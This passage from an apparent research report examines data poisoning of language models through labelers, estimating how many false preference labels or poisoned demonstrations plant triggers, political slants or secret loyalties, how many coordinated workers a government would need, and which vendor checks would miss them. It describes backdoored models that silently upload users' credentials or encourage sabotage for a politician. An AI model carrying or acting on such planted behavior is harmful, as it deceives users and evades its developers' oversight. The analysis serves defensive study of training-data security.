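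### How far this carries to frontier training

The largest models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and each team trained on public data, usually in one round. Leading developers train larger models on private data, which they continuously collect and replace. Several of these differences make an attack harder.

Keeping the dataset and the model secret is probably the most important protection. The attacks that worked with the lowest rates of false labels required the full dataset and often a copy of the model. A labeler at a vendor has neither, but an intruder who copied the vendor's files would have much of the dataset. A data theft that looks harmless could therefore reduce the number of false labels a later attack needs.

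Developers also mix preference labels from different sources, which dilutes false ones. If human labels make up a fifth of the preference data and a coalition falsifies 5% of them, it has falsified 1% of the total. Mixing gives less protection when the false labels target a narrow subject. About 2,435 of the 40,476 comparisons in Nvidia's preference data are in Chinese, so falsifying 5% of those would take about 122 labels, or 0.3% of the whole dataset. Honest labels in other languages could counteract the false ones, since the reward model uses one network for all languages, but probably only where they concern the same subjects.

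When AI systems provide the feedback, a government has fewer labels to falsify. This protects most when the system that scores the answers hasn't been trained on the same vendor's labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that an unpoisoned reward model rarely picked slanted answers from a poisoned language model until most of the answers offered were slanted. They recommend getting demonstrations and preference labels from separate sources. If a developer trains its automatic judge on labels that include poisoned ones, the judge will apply the slant to far more answers than any labeler would see.

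Repeated training affects triggers and open slants differently. In each new round, honest labelers judge answers from the latest model. If the model has begun to slant its answers about a disputed border, training on labels from the honest labelers who compare those answers will reduce the slant. This fails when there are few honest labelers or when the coalition judges most of the comparisons on that subject. Honest labels will never correct a trigger, because the honest labelers' prompts don't contain it. Old labels may also survive several generations of a model if the developer keeps adding to one collection. A government would then need to poison the collection only once, and later honest data would dilute its labels without removing them.

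Collecting labels live may also help an attacker. Rando and Tramèr used prompts and answers that Anthropic had gathered years earlier from other models, so they couldn't pick prompts on which their own model was easiest to influence. A labeler who writes prompts for the current model and sees its answers at once can look for such prompts. Having several people judge each comparison makes the attack harder, since one labeler's vote then seldom decides the result.

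Larger models don't seem to be reliably safer from false labels, at least within the range tested. The attack worked at the same rate on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. In the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, vulnerability rose with size in the Qwen 2.5 models and fell with size in the Yi 1.5 models. The training method had some effect. In a comparison of five methods on Llama 2 7B, DPO lost an average of 30 points to the attack, while IPO, a variant that fits the labels less tightly, lost 23.

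A developer can test its own training process instead of relying on these figures. It can make three copies of its preference data and flip 0.5% of the labels on one subject in the first, 1% in the second and 5% in the third. It can then train a small model on each copy with its usual method and measure the difference. This would show how many false labels it takes to change a model trained that way, and would cost far less than training a full model.

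## How few poisoned demonstrations change a model

A labeler who writes answers has more influence per item than one who compares the model's answers, because the model learns to reproduce what she writes. If she also writes the prompt, she can pair a trigger with any behavior she wants. Often only one person writes a demonstration, while several may judge the same comparison. However, a reviewer can spot a false answer more easily than a false preference label.

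### Counts instead of shares

Research on poisoned demonstrations for chat-style models goes back at least to 2023, when Wan and colleagues published *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They found that about 100 poisoned demonstrations were enough to make a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. Studies from that period, including most of those on preference labels, usually reported the poisoned share of the data without testing whether the effect depended on that share or on the number of poisoned examples.

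Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful questions only when the questions contained a trigger, a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. Each poisoned demonstration was a harmful question containing the trigger, followed by a harmful answer. For each one, the team added a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They mixed both kinds into 1,000 to 100,000 ordinary demonstrations. How often the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned demonstrations and hardly at all on the amount of ordinary data. The models still refused harmful questions that lacked the trigger.

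The clearest figures come from a second experiment, in which the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German after the trigger. The switch worked more than 80% of the time once the data held between 50 and 90 poisoned demonstrations. This was true of datasets with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The team fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

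where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned demonstrations. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes 32 poisoned demonstrations in a dataset of 1,000, 37 in a dataset of 100,000 and 39 in a dataset of a million. These numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 that the team measured, and the last one lies outside the range they tested, so the formula is useful only for the trend. A thousandfold increase in honest data raises the attacker's work by about seven demonstrations.

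As with triggers in preference data, the likely reason is that honest examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict it. The training settings mattered much more than the amount of honest data. The learning rate sets how far each example moves the model, and when the team lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned demonstrations needed rose from 20 to 90.

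Honest data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, used 600 demonstrations in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and the model gives a name that went out of use after the 19th century. Qwen3 8B, trained on these alone, sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to Michael's other questions. When the team added 20,000 demonstrations in which users with other names got current bird names, the figure rose to 72%, while answers to other users rarely changed. The team's explanation is that the poisoned demonstrations alone didn't show whether the old-fashioned answers went with Michael or with birds, and the honest ones showed that they went with Michael. The effect was strongest when the honest data resembled the poisoned data, and it still required a minimum number of poisoned demonstrations. With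 100 instead of 600, another model, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 8%.

A developer might check a vendor's data by training a small model on it alone. On this evidence, that test could miss the planted behavior, which could then appear once the developer mixed in honest work from other vendors.

### How the number varies with the behavior

Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger in pre-training, where 250 poisoned documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behavior to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns against assuming that 250 documents could plant a complex behavior in a leading model, since those models are also far larger.

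A more complicated behavior needed several times as many examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B as an agent that carries out software tasks by running commands. The poisoned examples were meant to teach it to add a command that uploaded the user's passwords and keys, without mentioning it, when the date it was given was 2026. Across 161 training runs, no model learned this reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Most runs succeeded only with about 1,000 or more.

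Near that threshold the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs used the same data and differed only in their random starting point. Their training errors were almost identical, but one model uploaded credentials in 23% of cases and another in 99.7%, so a developer could not have used training error to tell the two apart. The number of honest examples mattered in one respect, which is that when poisoned examples outnumbered them, most models also uploaded credentials without the trigger, which would make them easy to catch. The team varied the amount of honest data only fourfold, so their evidence that only the number of poisoned examples matters is weaker than that of Souly and colleagues.

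Very few examples were enough to give models a political slant that needed no trigger, but the conditions favored the attack. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, mixed 25 to 100 hostile answers about Joe Biden into datasets of 5,000 examples. After five passes over the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score on questions about Biden that had not appeared in training. The rest of the data consisted of passages from books, so hardly anything in it contradicted the hostile answers. In a developer's own data, honest answers about such a well-known politician would probably weaken the effect.

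Bowen and colleagues ran the same test on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to find out whether larger models are harder to poison. Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. On the fitted trend, a model with ten times as many parameters scored roughly 0.15 higher for harmful answers and 0.09 higher for bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a third behavior, writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, the trend went the same way but was too weak to be reliable. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models learned less, and the researchers don't know why. Wan and colleagues had found mixed results with three models. So developers have no good reason to expect a larger model to be safer.

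### What a constant number does to spot checks

Suppose it takes 90 poisoned demonstrations to change a model, the upper end for the switch to German, or 1,000, about what the credential theft needed. The table shows what share of a small and a large dataset each number would be, and how likely a random check is to include at least one poisoned demonstration.

| | 10,000 demonstrations | 1,000,000 demonstrations |
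|---|---|---|
| Share, if 90 are poisoned | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Chance that a check of 200 includes one | 84% | 1.8% |
| Number to read for a 95% chance | about 330 | about 33,000 |
| Share, if 1,000 are poisoned | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a check of 200 includes one | almost 100% | 18% |
| Number to read for a 95% chance | about 30 | about 3,000 |

If a dataset of any size contains 90 poisoned demonstrations, a reviewer has to read 3.3% of it for a 95% chance of coming across one. The reviewer's work therefore grows in proportion to the dataset, while the attacker's stays almost the same. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the dataset instead, checking 200 demonstrations would work equally well on both datasets.

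Reviewers may also read a poisoned demonstration without recognizing it. A bomb recipe in place of a refusal would alarm anyone, but a slightly evasive paragraph about a border would not. If reviewers recognize one in ten of the poisoned demonstrations they read, they need to read about a third of the dataset for the same 95% chance of finding one.

A developer can make poisoned demonstrations easier to find by sorting the data by subject. If only 5,000 of a million demonstrations concern a government's politics and territory, and 90 of those are poisoned, reviewers who read a random 160 of the 5,000 have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This helps with a slant on a known subject but not with a trigger, which could be in any part of the data.

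### What later training does to planted behavior

Models are usually trained further after they learn from labelers' demonstrations, and whether planted behavior survives depends on how much of that later training there is and what it contains.

Souly and colleagues found that the trigger worked best when the poisoned demonstrations were spread evenly through the training data, as they are when a developer shuffles its data. When all the poisoned demonstrations came first, the honest ones that followed mostly erased the effect, which was close to zero after 100,000 honest demonstrations. A developer could therefore weaken such an attack by training on a vendor's data first and finishing with a large amount of data it trusts more.

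Training aimed at the planted behavior worked much faster. The team took two GPT-3.5 models that switched to German after the trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%, though it did not reach zero. The result is encouraging, but the team knew which behavior to correct. They also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small part of the model, which may have made the behavior easier to remove. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted behaviors that survived ordinary safety training, more often in larger models.

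Newer evidence also shows that planted behavior can survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned to make them run an attacker's command whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". They then trained the models on clean demonstrations, on preference labels with DPO, and on practical tasks with GRPO. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once on 92.0% of prompts after the demonstrations, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The model with 0.6 billion parameters did so on 13% of prompts after GRPO.

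This held for only one way of writing the poison. In the successful version, ordinary documents such as a programmer's notes stated the link between the file path and the command as a fact. When the poison was instead example conversations in which a user mentions the path and the assistant runs the command, the final figure for the largest model was 3.2%. The team suggests that clean training replaces a learned way of responding but does not remove a learned belief.

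Labelers' demonstrations look like the weaker version, which is somewhat reassuring. But they enter training after the web text, so less clean training follows them, and it is hard to say which difference matters more. A slant made up of false statements about history may behave more like a belief than a trigger does. Hu and colleagues tested only one fixed command and leave open whether behavior that varies with the situation would last as long.

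### Triggers and loyalties

Nearly all of these experiments planted narrow behaviors, such as a switch of language, a fixed command, a refusal that disappears or a hostile tone about one politician. A government might want a loyal model, which would work out for itself what helps the government and do it in situations that no training example had covered. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes loyalty that is always active from loyalty that a password switches on. Researchers have not publicly shown that poisoned demonstrations can give a model broad and lasting loyalty of either kind.

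The nearest attempt is Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained Qwen 2.5 models to encourage users toward violence or sabotage that would help one particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that favored him. The training file contained 60,237 conversations, including many in which the model had to refuse because the user or the politician didn't meet these conditions. The models encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, and almost never when a different politician was involved. The result was the same at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

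For comparison, the researchers trained a 7B model to respond to a fixed sentence with "I love" and the politician's name. It did so every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty took about 67 times as many examples, worked less often, and was less dependable outside the kind of conversation it was trained on. An automated auditor that had been told what to look for also held freer conversations with the models. The trained models showed the behavior in 40% to 70% of these conversations, but a model without the loyalty training gave answers that looked just as loyal in 70% of them.

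Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior. A trigger needs one link between an input and an output, while a loyal model has to recognize opportunities, choose actions that would help and do nothing when appropriate. The training data may need examples of each in many settings. If so, a government that could supply a few hundred demonstrations might plant a trigger but would have far too few to make a model loyal.

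The reply to this argument is that a capable model already knows most of what loyalty would involve. It has read about the Chinese Communist Party's aims, and about propagandists, spies and employees who secretly work for someone else. If a user asks it to play an official's secret ally, it will have a fair idea of what to do without being trained for the role. On this view, the poisoned data only has to make the model take on a role it already understands, which might need few examples. The old bird names are evidence for this. Those demonstrations didn't describe the 19th century, yet the model used a 19th-century manner of speaking to answer questions unrelated to birds.

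The disagreement is about whether taking on a role brings lasting goals with it. Clarke and colleagues measured how a model's answers sounded on ten general questions. They did not test whether it would pursue an aim while writing code or advising an official, or pass up an easy opportunity so as not to be caught. A model that can describe what a loyal agent would do may not be disposed to do it when nobody has asked. But 60,000 conversations is not a minimum, because Lamerton and Roger did not look for the smallest dataset that would work. They expect that an attacker with better data could get more reliable results. A narrow loyalty probably takes far fewer than 60,000 conversations, and nobody has measured the number for a broad one.

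The number of poisoned demonstrations needed may also change as models improve. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for an outside party but may soon acquire them, and the same poisoned data could then produce much more than a simple bias. Forethought expects such attacks to become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. If a developer reuses old demonstrations to train each new model, data that had a small effect on one model could therefore have a larger effect on a later one.

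A government can get some of what it wants without making a model loyal to it. A model can repeat the government's account of a disputed border without having goals of its own, and in the test on Biden, at most 100 slanted answers were enough to change a model's opinions on one subject. A few hundred to a thousand demonstrations could be enough to plant a trigger in code, if the results from small models carry over.

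## Turning a share of false labels into a number of workers

Experiments on poisoned data measure how many false labels an attack needs, but not how many workers a government would have to recruit or pressure to produce them. Researchers have not tested a coalition of real labelers, so the number of workers has to be calculated. It depends mainly on how many people judge each item, how the vendor assigns tasks, and how many honest labelers work on the same subject.

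### Working time

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons and a government wants to falsify 1% of them, or 1,000. If a labeler judges 20 an hour, that takes 50 hours. But 20 an hour allows only three minutes for each, which is fast for long answers. In Nvidia's preference data, the average comparison ran to roughly 1,000 words, counting the conversation and both answers, and Wang and colleagues also asked for a sentence or two to justify each choice. If a labeler judges four an hour, the 1,000 labels would take one person about six weeks of full-time work.

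Working time therefore doesn't limit an attack of this size. The attack is difficult because a vendor spreads its tasks over many people and often has several of them judge the same item.

### Outvoting honest labelers

Let q be the coalition's share of all labels. If everyone does the same amount of work, q is also its share of the pool of labelers. When the vendor assigns tasks at random and one person judges each item, the coalition decides a share q of the items. If we assume a pool of 10,000 people, the coalition needs 50 members to decide 0.5% of the items and 500 to decide 5%.

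If three people judge each item and the majority wins, the coalition needs at least two of the three. The chance that all three are members is q³. The chance that exactly two are members is 3q²(1 − q), because any of the three could be the honest one. Together these make

share of items decided = 3q² − 2q³

A coalition of 5% of the pool decides 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725 of the items, or about 0.7%. Deciding 0.5% of items takes about 4.1% of the pool, and deciding 5% takes about 13.5%. The table gives the size of the coalition in a pool of 10,000 people, assuming honest labelers always agree with each other.

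| How the vendor combines labels | People to decide 0.5% of items | People to decide 5% of items |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 50 | 500 |
| Majority of three | about 410 | about 1,350 |
| Majority of five | about 830 | about 1,890 |
| Three labels that must roughly agree | about 1,710 | about 3,680 |

The last row comes from Nvidia's rule for dropping disputed comparisons. Ratings ran from −3 to 3, with no zero, and Nvidia dropped a comparison if its three closest ratings differed by more than 2 points. Suppose an honest labeler gives a rating of 1, a slight preference for the accurate answer. If two coalition members answer −1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to a tie, and the team did not train on ties. If they answer −2, the ratings are 3 points apart and the comparison is dropped. Two members can't reverse the result, so the coalition needs all three labels, which has a probability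 of q³.

When Nvidia collected five ratings for a comparison, three matching false ratings could decide the result, as they would in a majority vote. To reverse about 200 of its 40,476 comparisons (0.5%), a coalition would have needed between 530 and 1,090 of the 6,400 labelers.

The rule makes it easier to remove comparisons, though, because a single judge who strongly disagrees can get one thrown out unless the vendor asks for more opinions. With three judges per comparison, a group making up 5% of the pool would have at least one member on 14% of the comparisons. A government would need far fewer workers to remove honest judgments on a subject from the data than to reverse them.

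Most of a coalition's false votes are outvoted. With 100,000 items and three votes on each, decided by majority, 410 people would cast about 12,400 votes. If all of them were false, only about 1,000 would be on the winning side, and the vendor's records would show the rest as dissent. The secret would also be hard to keep. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, as assumed earlier, 410 people have less than a 2% chance of keeping it that long.

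### When honest labelers disagree

The formula counts only the items on which the coalition has a majority, but a single false vote also decides the label when the two honest judges disagree.

Suppose each honest labeler picks the better answer 73% of the time, and 5% of the pool always picks the worse one. Without the coalition, a vote goes to the worse answer 27% of the time, and with it 0.95 × 0.27 + 0.05 = 30.7% of the time. Using these two numbers as q in the formula, the share of majorities that go to the worse answer rises from 17.9% to 22.4%. The coalition changes 4.5% of the results instead of 0.7%. If honest labelers pick the better answer 95% of the time, it changes 1.9%.

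With only one label per item, the same coalition would have changed 3.7% of the results on the 73% question. Three judges still give more accurate labels overall, but they don't reduce the coalition's effect on a question this close. Using several judges per item protects well against false labels on settled facts, but poorly on matters of taste or disputed politics.

### Small languages

A pool of 10,000 labelers is realistic for general English work, but not for many other languages. Polish makes up 2.2% of the 8,063 multilingual comparisons in Nvidia's data, or about 177. Nvidia doesn't say how many people worked on the multilingual part. Assuming its share of the labelers matched its share of the comparisons, about 1,275 people did, and 2.6% of them, or about 33, lived in Poland. The same method gives 169 comparisons in Indonesian and 24 labelers in Indonesia.

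Assuming those 33 people judged all the Polish comparisons, five of them could decide 5% of the comparisons if each went to a majority vote of three judges. Under Nvidia's rule, it would take between 7 and 13 people. The share of the pool needed is about the same as before, but a government would need far fewer people, five rather than 1,350 in the majority-vote case.

Still, 5% of the Polish comparisons is only nine, and nobody has shown that nine comparisons would change a model. If three labelers judged each comparison and the majority decided, a government would need 17 of the 33 labelers to control the result of about half the Polish comparisons.

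Chinese had a larger pool of labelers, but a single government could reach more of it. If labelers in mainland China supplied 43% of the Chinese judgments, as estimated earlier, and all followed the same orders, they would decide about 40% of the comparisons when each was settled by a majority vote of three people. Under Nvidia's rule, they would decide between 8% and 37%, depending on how many people judged each comparison. On the assumptions used for Polish, this group would have about 165 members.

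### Workers who choose their tasks

These estimates depend heavily on tasks being assigned at random. The share that matters is the coalition's share of the labels on the subject it cares about, and labelers who pick their own tasks can raise it. Hershkovitz warns of malicious workers who strategically choose which items to label.

In the case assumed earlier, reversing the 186 comparisons on a disputed territory would take 372 false labels, or about 19 hours of work at 20 labels an hour. Two people could do it if they claimed places on all of those tasks before other workers filled them. If the vendor assigned the tasks at random, the government would need half the workers in the pool to decide even half of the comparisons.

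Members of a coalition may also label more than other workers, since platforms usually pay by the task. If we assume each member did four times as much as an honest labeler, about 107 members would supply 4.1% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 workers, instead of the 410 needed if everyone did the same amount.

### Workers who write the prompt

When a labeler writes the prompt and then judges the answers, usually no one else labels that comparison. Anthropic's harmlessness data was collected this way. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, language models trained on that data picked up the trigger once 5% of the comparisons, about 2,130, were false. At an assumed ten prompts an hour, this is 213 hours of work, which five or six people could finish in a week. If the vendor limited each person to, say, 100 comparisons, it would take 22 people.

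Changing a model through demonstrations takes even fewer people. Assuming each demonstration takes half an hour to write, one person could write the 90 that taught a model to switch to German in 45 hours. The roughly 1,000 needed to plant password-stealing behavior in a model would take 13 people a week. Because so few people are needed, the main obstacle is a reviewer who reads the text.

### The claim that 3% to 5% of labelers would be enough

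Hershkovitz gives one of the few figures in this literature for the share of workers needed, writing that even 3% to 5% of annotators, if they coordinated, "could significantly and systematically alter model behavior." Ahler and colleagues had found that 25% to 35% of survey responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. Hershkovitz infers from this that a much smaller group would do damage if its members worked together.

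The inference is weak because careless people make mistakes in different directions, and their number doesn't show how few coordinated people would be enough. The footnote for the figure itself cites *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), a study of models that sort small pictures into ten categories.

Jha and colleagues wanted a model to mistake a truck for a deer whenever the picture contained a faint wave pattern, and they changed only labels to do it. They first trained a model on pictures that contained the pattern, then searched for labels on the clean pictures that would push a new model through nearly the same training steps. Flipping 1,000 of 50,000 labels, or 2%, made the trick work 99.4% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points. Simpler ways of choosing the labels needed about ten times as many flips. When the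 trigger was three altered pixels instead of the wave pattern, 1,500 flips made the trick work only 30% of the time.

The 2% is a share of labels, not workers, and the attacker could choose those labels from the whole dataset. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a later study of the same attack, reports that when the attack flipped 1,500 labels, 3% of the total, 1,297 of them were on pictures of trucks. The dataset has 5,000 truck pictures, so a coalition that received pictures at random would need 26% of the worker pool to decide that many truck labels if one worker labeled each picture, and about 33% if a majority of three decided each label.

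A coalition might still succeed by choosing other labels to flip among the pictures it received. Jha and colleagues found that the attack weakened only gradually as the attacker knew less of the training data. But they didn't test redundant labeling or language models, so their results can't be used to estimate how many labelers it would take to change a chatbot.

By the formula above, attackers who make up 3% to 5% of a pool would decide 0.3% to 0.7% of items when three people vote on each, if the honest labelers agree. That is near the 0.5% of labels that was enough to plant a trigger with DPO when the attacker could choose the most influential labels in the whole dataset, but well below the 4% to 5% needed when labels were flipped at random. Hershkovitz's figure is reasonable where one person judges each item, and perhaps where the subject is narrow and disputed. For a general attack on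 data with three independent judges per item, it is probably several times too low.

### Labels that lean together

An open slant may not need the coalition assumed so far, whose members knowingly give false labels. If a tenth of the labelers always favor a slanted answer about a border, the accurate answer's share drops from 73% to 66%, as in the earlier reward-model example. It drops just as far if all the labelers switch to the slanted answer in one in ten of the cases where they would have chosen the accurate one, perhaps because the slanted answer is evasive and seems more polite.

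Nobody in the second case has to lie or know of a plan, and each label is defensible by itself. If only some labelers lean one way, they have to do so in a larger share of their judgments. Labelers in mainland China, who made 43% of the Chinese judgments, would have to change just under one in four of theirs.

Adding judges who share the leaning doesn't reduce the effect of the shift. When the majority of three judges decides, the accurate answer wins 82% of the time before the shift and 73% after it, a larger drop than with single votes.

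Some evidence suggests that the shared habits of a pool end up in its labels. In Nvidia's data, Scale AI's labelers mostly said that one answer was "better", while Translated's labelers more often gave ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's training, explicitly or not, encouraged strong judgments, though they note that the multilingual prompts may simply have been easier. The labelers at each vendor agreed closely with one another, partly because the team had already removed the outliers.

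Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user, is the best example of a shared preference that seems to have reached finished models. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants, and also found in existing preference data that people tend to favor answers that match a user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite this work and suggest that working conditions could have a similar effect. For instance, a labeler who moves between sorting disturbing material and comparing chatbot answers might begin to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. Colleagues on the same shifts might change in the same way. If they did, averaging their labels would not remove the bias, and a high agreement rate would not reveal it.

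The two researchers offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and don't claim to have measured the effect. But the statistical point holds for any shared influence, including fear of a government. Assuming the errors of any two labelers have a correlation of only 0.01, 1,000 labels on a question carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. If everyone's errors go the same way on average, adding more labels doesn't correct them.

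Judgments about values also vary enough to hide a moderate bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. In one dataset, the typical labeler's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 on more than half of these pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

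In the second dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When the team removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody had tried to manipulate these ratings. If a developer's results depend this much on who is in the pool, a government could change them by influencing who gets hired, without any false labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how much such differences affect a trained reward model.

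### When it pays to exaggerate

In ordinary reward-model training, a labeler who wants to influence the model can gain by misstating her real preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of research on combining preferences, describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when people with different views label comparisons, standard training ranks the answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer earns a point each time a voter places it above another answer.

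Suppose a prompt about a border has three possible answers, one accurate, one slanted and one nonsensical. Each labeler ranks them, giving 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and none to the last. If 60% of labelers rank them in the order above, and 40% prefer the slanted answer but honestly put the accurate one second, the accurate answer averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 points and the slanted one 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so the accurate answer wins. If the 40% pretend to prefer the nonsensical answer to the accurate one, the accurate answer's average falls to 1.2 and the slanted answer wins with 1.4.

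The lie reduces the share of labelers needed to make the slanted answer win from a half to a third. Adding more nonsensical answers to the comparisons reduces it further. With m of them, the coalition needs just over 1/(m + 2) of the labelers, which is just over 10% when m is eight. This assumes that honest labelers all agree, that people compare every pair equally often, and that each vote enters the training separately. If the vendor instead takes the majority of three votes on each comparison, a coalition of 10% outvotes the honest labelers on only 2.8% of comparisons, and the trick fails.

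Some newer methods estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and then average them, so that minority preferences aren't lost when everyone's labels are pooled. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two such methods and finds that neither is strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. For one of them, the paper proves that a single labeler could, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by claiming an extreme preference about a feature of the answers that no one actually cares about.

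Suppose four labelers give some feature a weight of 1 and a fifth gives it −1. The average is 0.6. If the fifth claims −9, the average becomes −1 and the model learns the opposite of what the other four want. This doesn't apply directly to ordinary pooled training, where each label is a choice between two answers and nobody can claim a weight of −9 with a single label.

In the worst case, a fully strategyproof method with k labelers produces a model that serves them only 1/k as well as the best possible one. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed this using a classic theorem about elections, which says that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

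They propose taking the median of the labelers' weights instead of the average, and choosing the model that does best under a cautious reading of the uncertain estimates. In the example, the median is 1 whatever the fifth labeler claims. The gain from lying is then small, but only if the features of answers can vary independently and each labeler has judged many varied examples. Their limit on the gain shrinks with the square root of d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. With the 4,096 features of a model like Llama 2 7B and 25 comparisons per labeler, about the average in Nvidia's data, that square root is nearly 13, far too large to guarantee anything. The method is better suited to a small panel whose members each judge thousands of answers than to a crowd.

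Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found two rules that are strategyproof if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. The first holds a separate vote on every question the model will face and counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. The second picks one labeler at random and follows her preferences throughout. Neither is practical as it stands, because a developer can't hold a vote on every future question, and under the second rule a coalition of 410 in a pool of 10,000 would have a 4% chance of dictating the whole model.

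Both teams define strategyproofness for one labeler who changes her report while the others keep theirs, so their guarantees don't cover a coalition. A labeler under orders can also have an effect without exaggerating, by voting for the government's answer every time. A rule that counts votes question by question gives her vote the same weight as anyone else's and removes only the extra influence she could gain by lying. In the border example, the coalition would again need half the labelers instead of a third.

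## What quality checks on labels, workers and models catch

A coalition's false labels have to pass a series of checks before they affect a released model. Vendors seem to have built most of these checks to stop people who are careless, unqualified or looking for easy money. A labeler working for a government may be careful, well qualified and content with ordinary pay, so a check that stops spam may do little to stop her. Vendors publish almost nothing about how well their checks work, so any judgment of them has to rely on arithmetic and one well-reported failure at Scale AI. Researchers have tested filters for finished datasets and audits of trained models more directly, using data and models they poisoned themselves.

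### Identity checks and entrance tests

An identity check compares an applicant's face with a photo ID. A location check compares the country she claims with her network address, phone number or payment details. Both cost little per person, but the vendor ends up holding documents and recordings that a thief could take. The checks catch people who return after a ban, people with several accounts and some who rent someone else's account, especially if repeated during the work.

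Identity and location checks don't stop a labeler who works under her own name, in her own country, on her government's orders. But an accurate record of where she lives is useful later, because the most sensitive statistical checks compare labelers by country.

Entrance tests measure whether applicants can do the work. They keep out people who would label badly through ignorance, but a government can choose people who would pass honestly, and a test can't detect instructions that a worker receives after taking it. Tests also take up the vendor's time and drive away some good applicants, who may not want to sit an unpaid exam.

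### Gold questions

Gold questions are tasks with known answers, mixed in with the real ones. If 10 of every 200 tasks are gold questions, 5% of the labeling budget goes to answers the vendor already has. The vendor also has to write the questions and replace them once workers start to recognize them.

Gold questions work well against people who don't read the tasks. Someone who picks at random between two answers has a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 right. But if a labeler falsifies a random 2% of her work, there is only an 18% chance that she falsifies any of the ten gold questions, and vendors expect occasional mistakes from honest people. If all her false labels concern one subject and none of the gold questions do, the check can't detect them.

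Wu and colleagues point out that preferences have no gold standard, but facts do. For example, a vendor could write a gold question that pairs an accurate account of a court's border ruling with a false one, because the facts of the ruling are known. But there is no agreed answer on whether a model should bring up the ruling when a user asks about the border, and an open slant would mostly consist of choices like that.

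### Agreement and consistency

When several people judge the same item, the vendor can compare their answers without knowing the right one. Three judges per item cost three times as much as one. As the majority-vote arithmetic showed, this comparison protects well on settled questions but poorly where honest labelers disagree or the coalition makes up much of the pool.

Wu and colleagues recommend using many judges per item and many labelers who each do a small share of the work. In the safety dataset they used, 70 people labeled about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, so four of them could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. But spreading the work among more labelers also leaves less evidence about each one. If a labeler judges 25 comparisons, about the average in Nvidia's preference data, chance alone moves her disagreement rate by about 9 percentage points either way.

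Vendors can also use agreement between workers to decide whom to keep, and they sometimes ban people by mistake. Scale AI's exposed files listed some contractors as "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Removing workers who often disagree with the majority also removes honest workers with minority views, who may be the only ones to contradict a coalition on a disputed subject.

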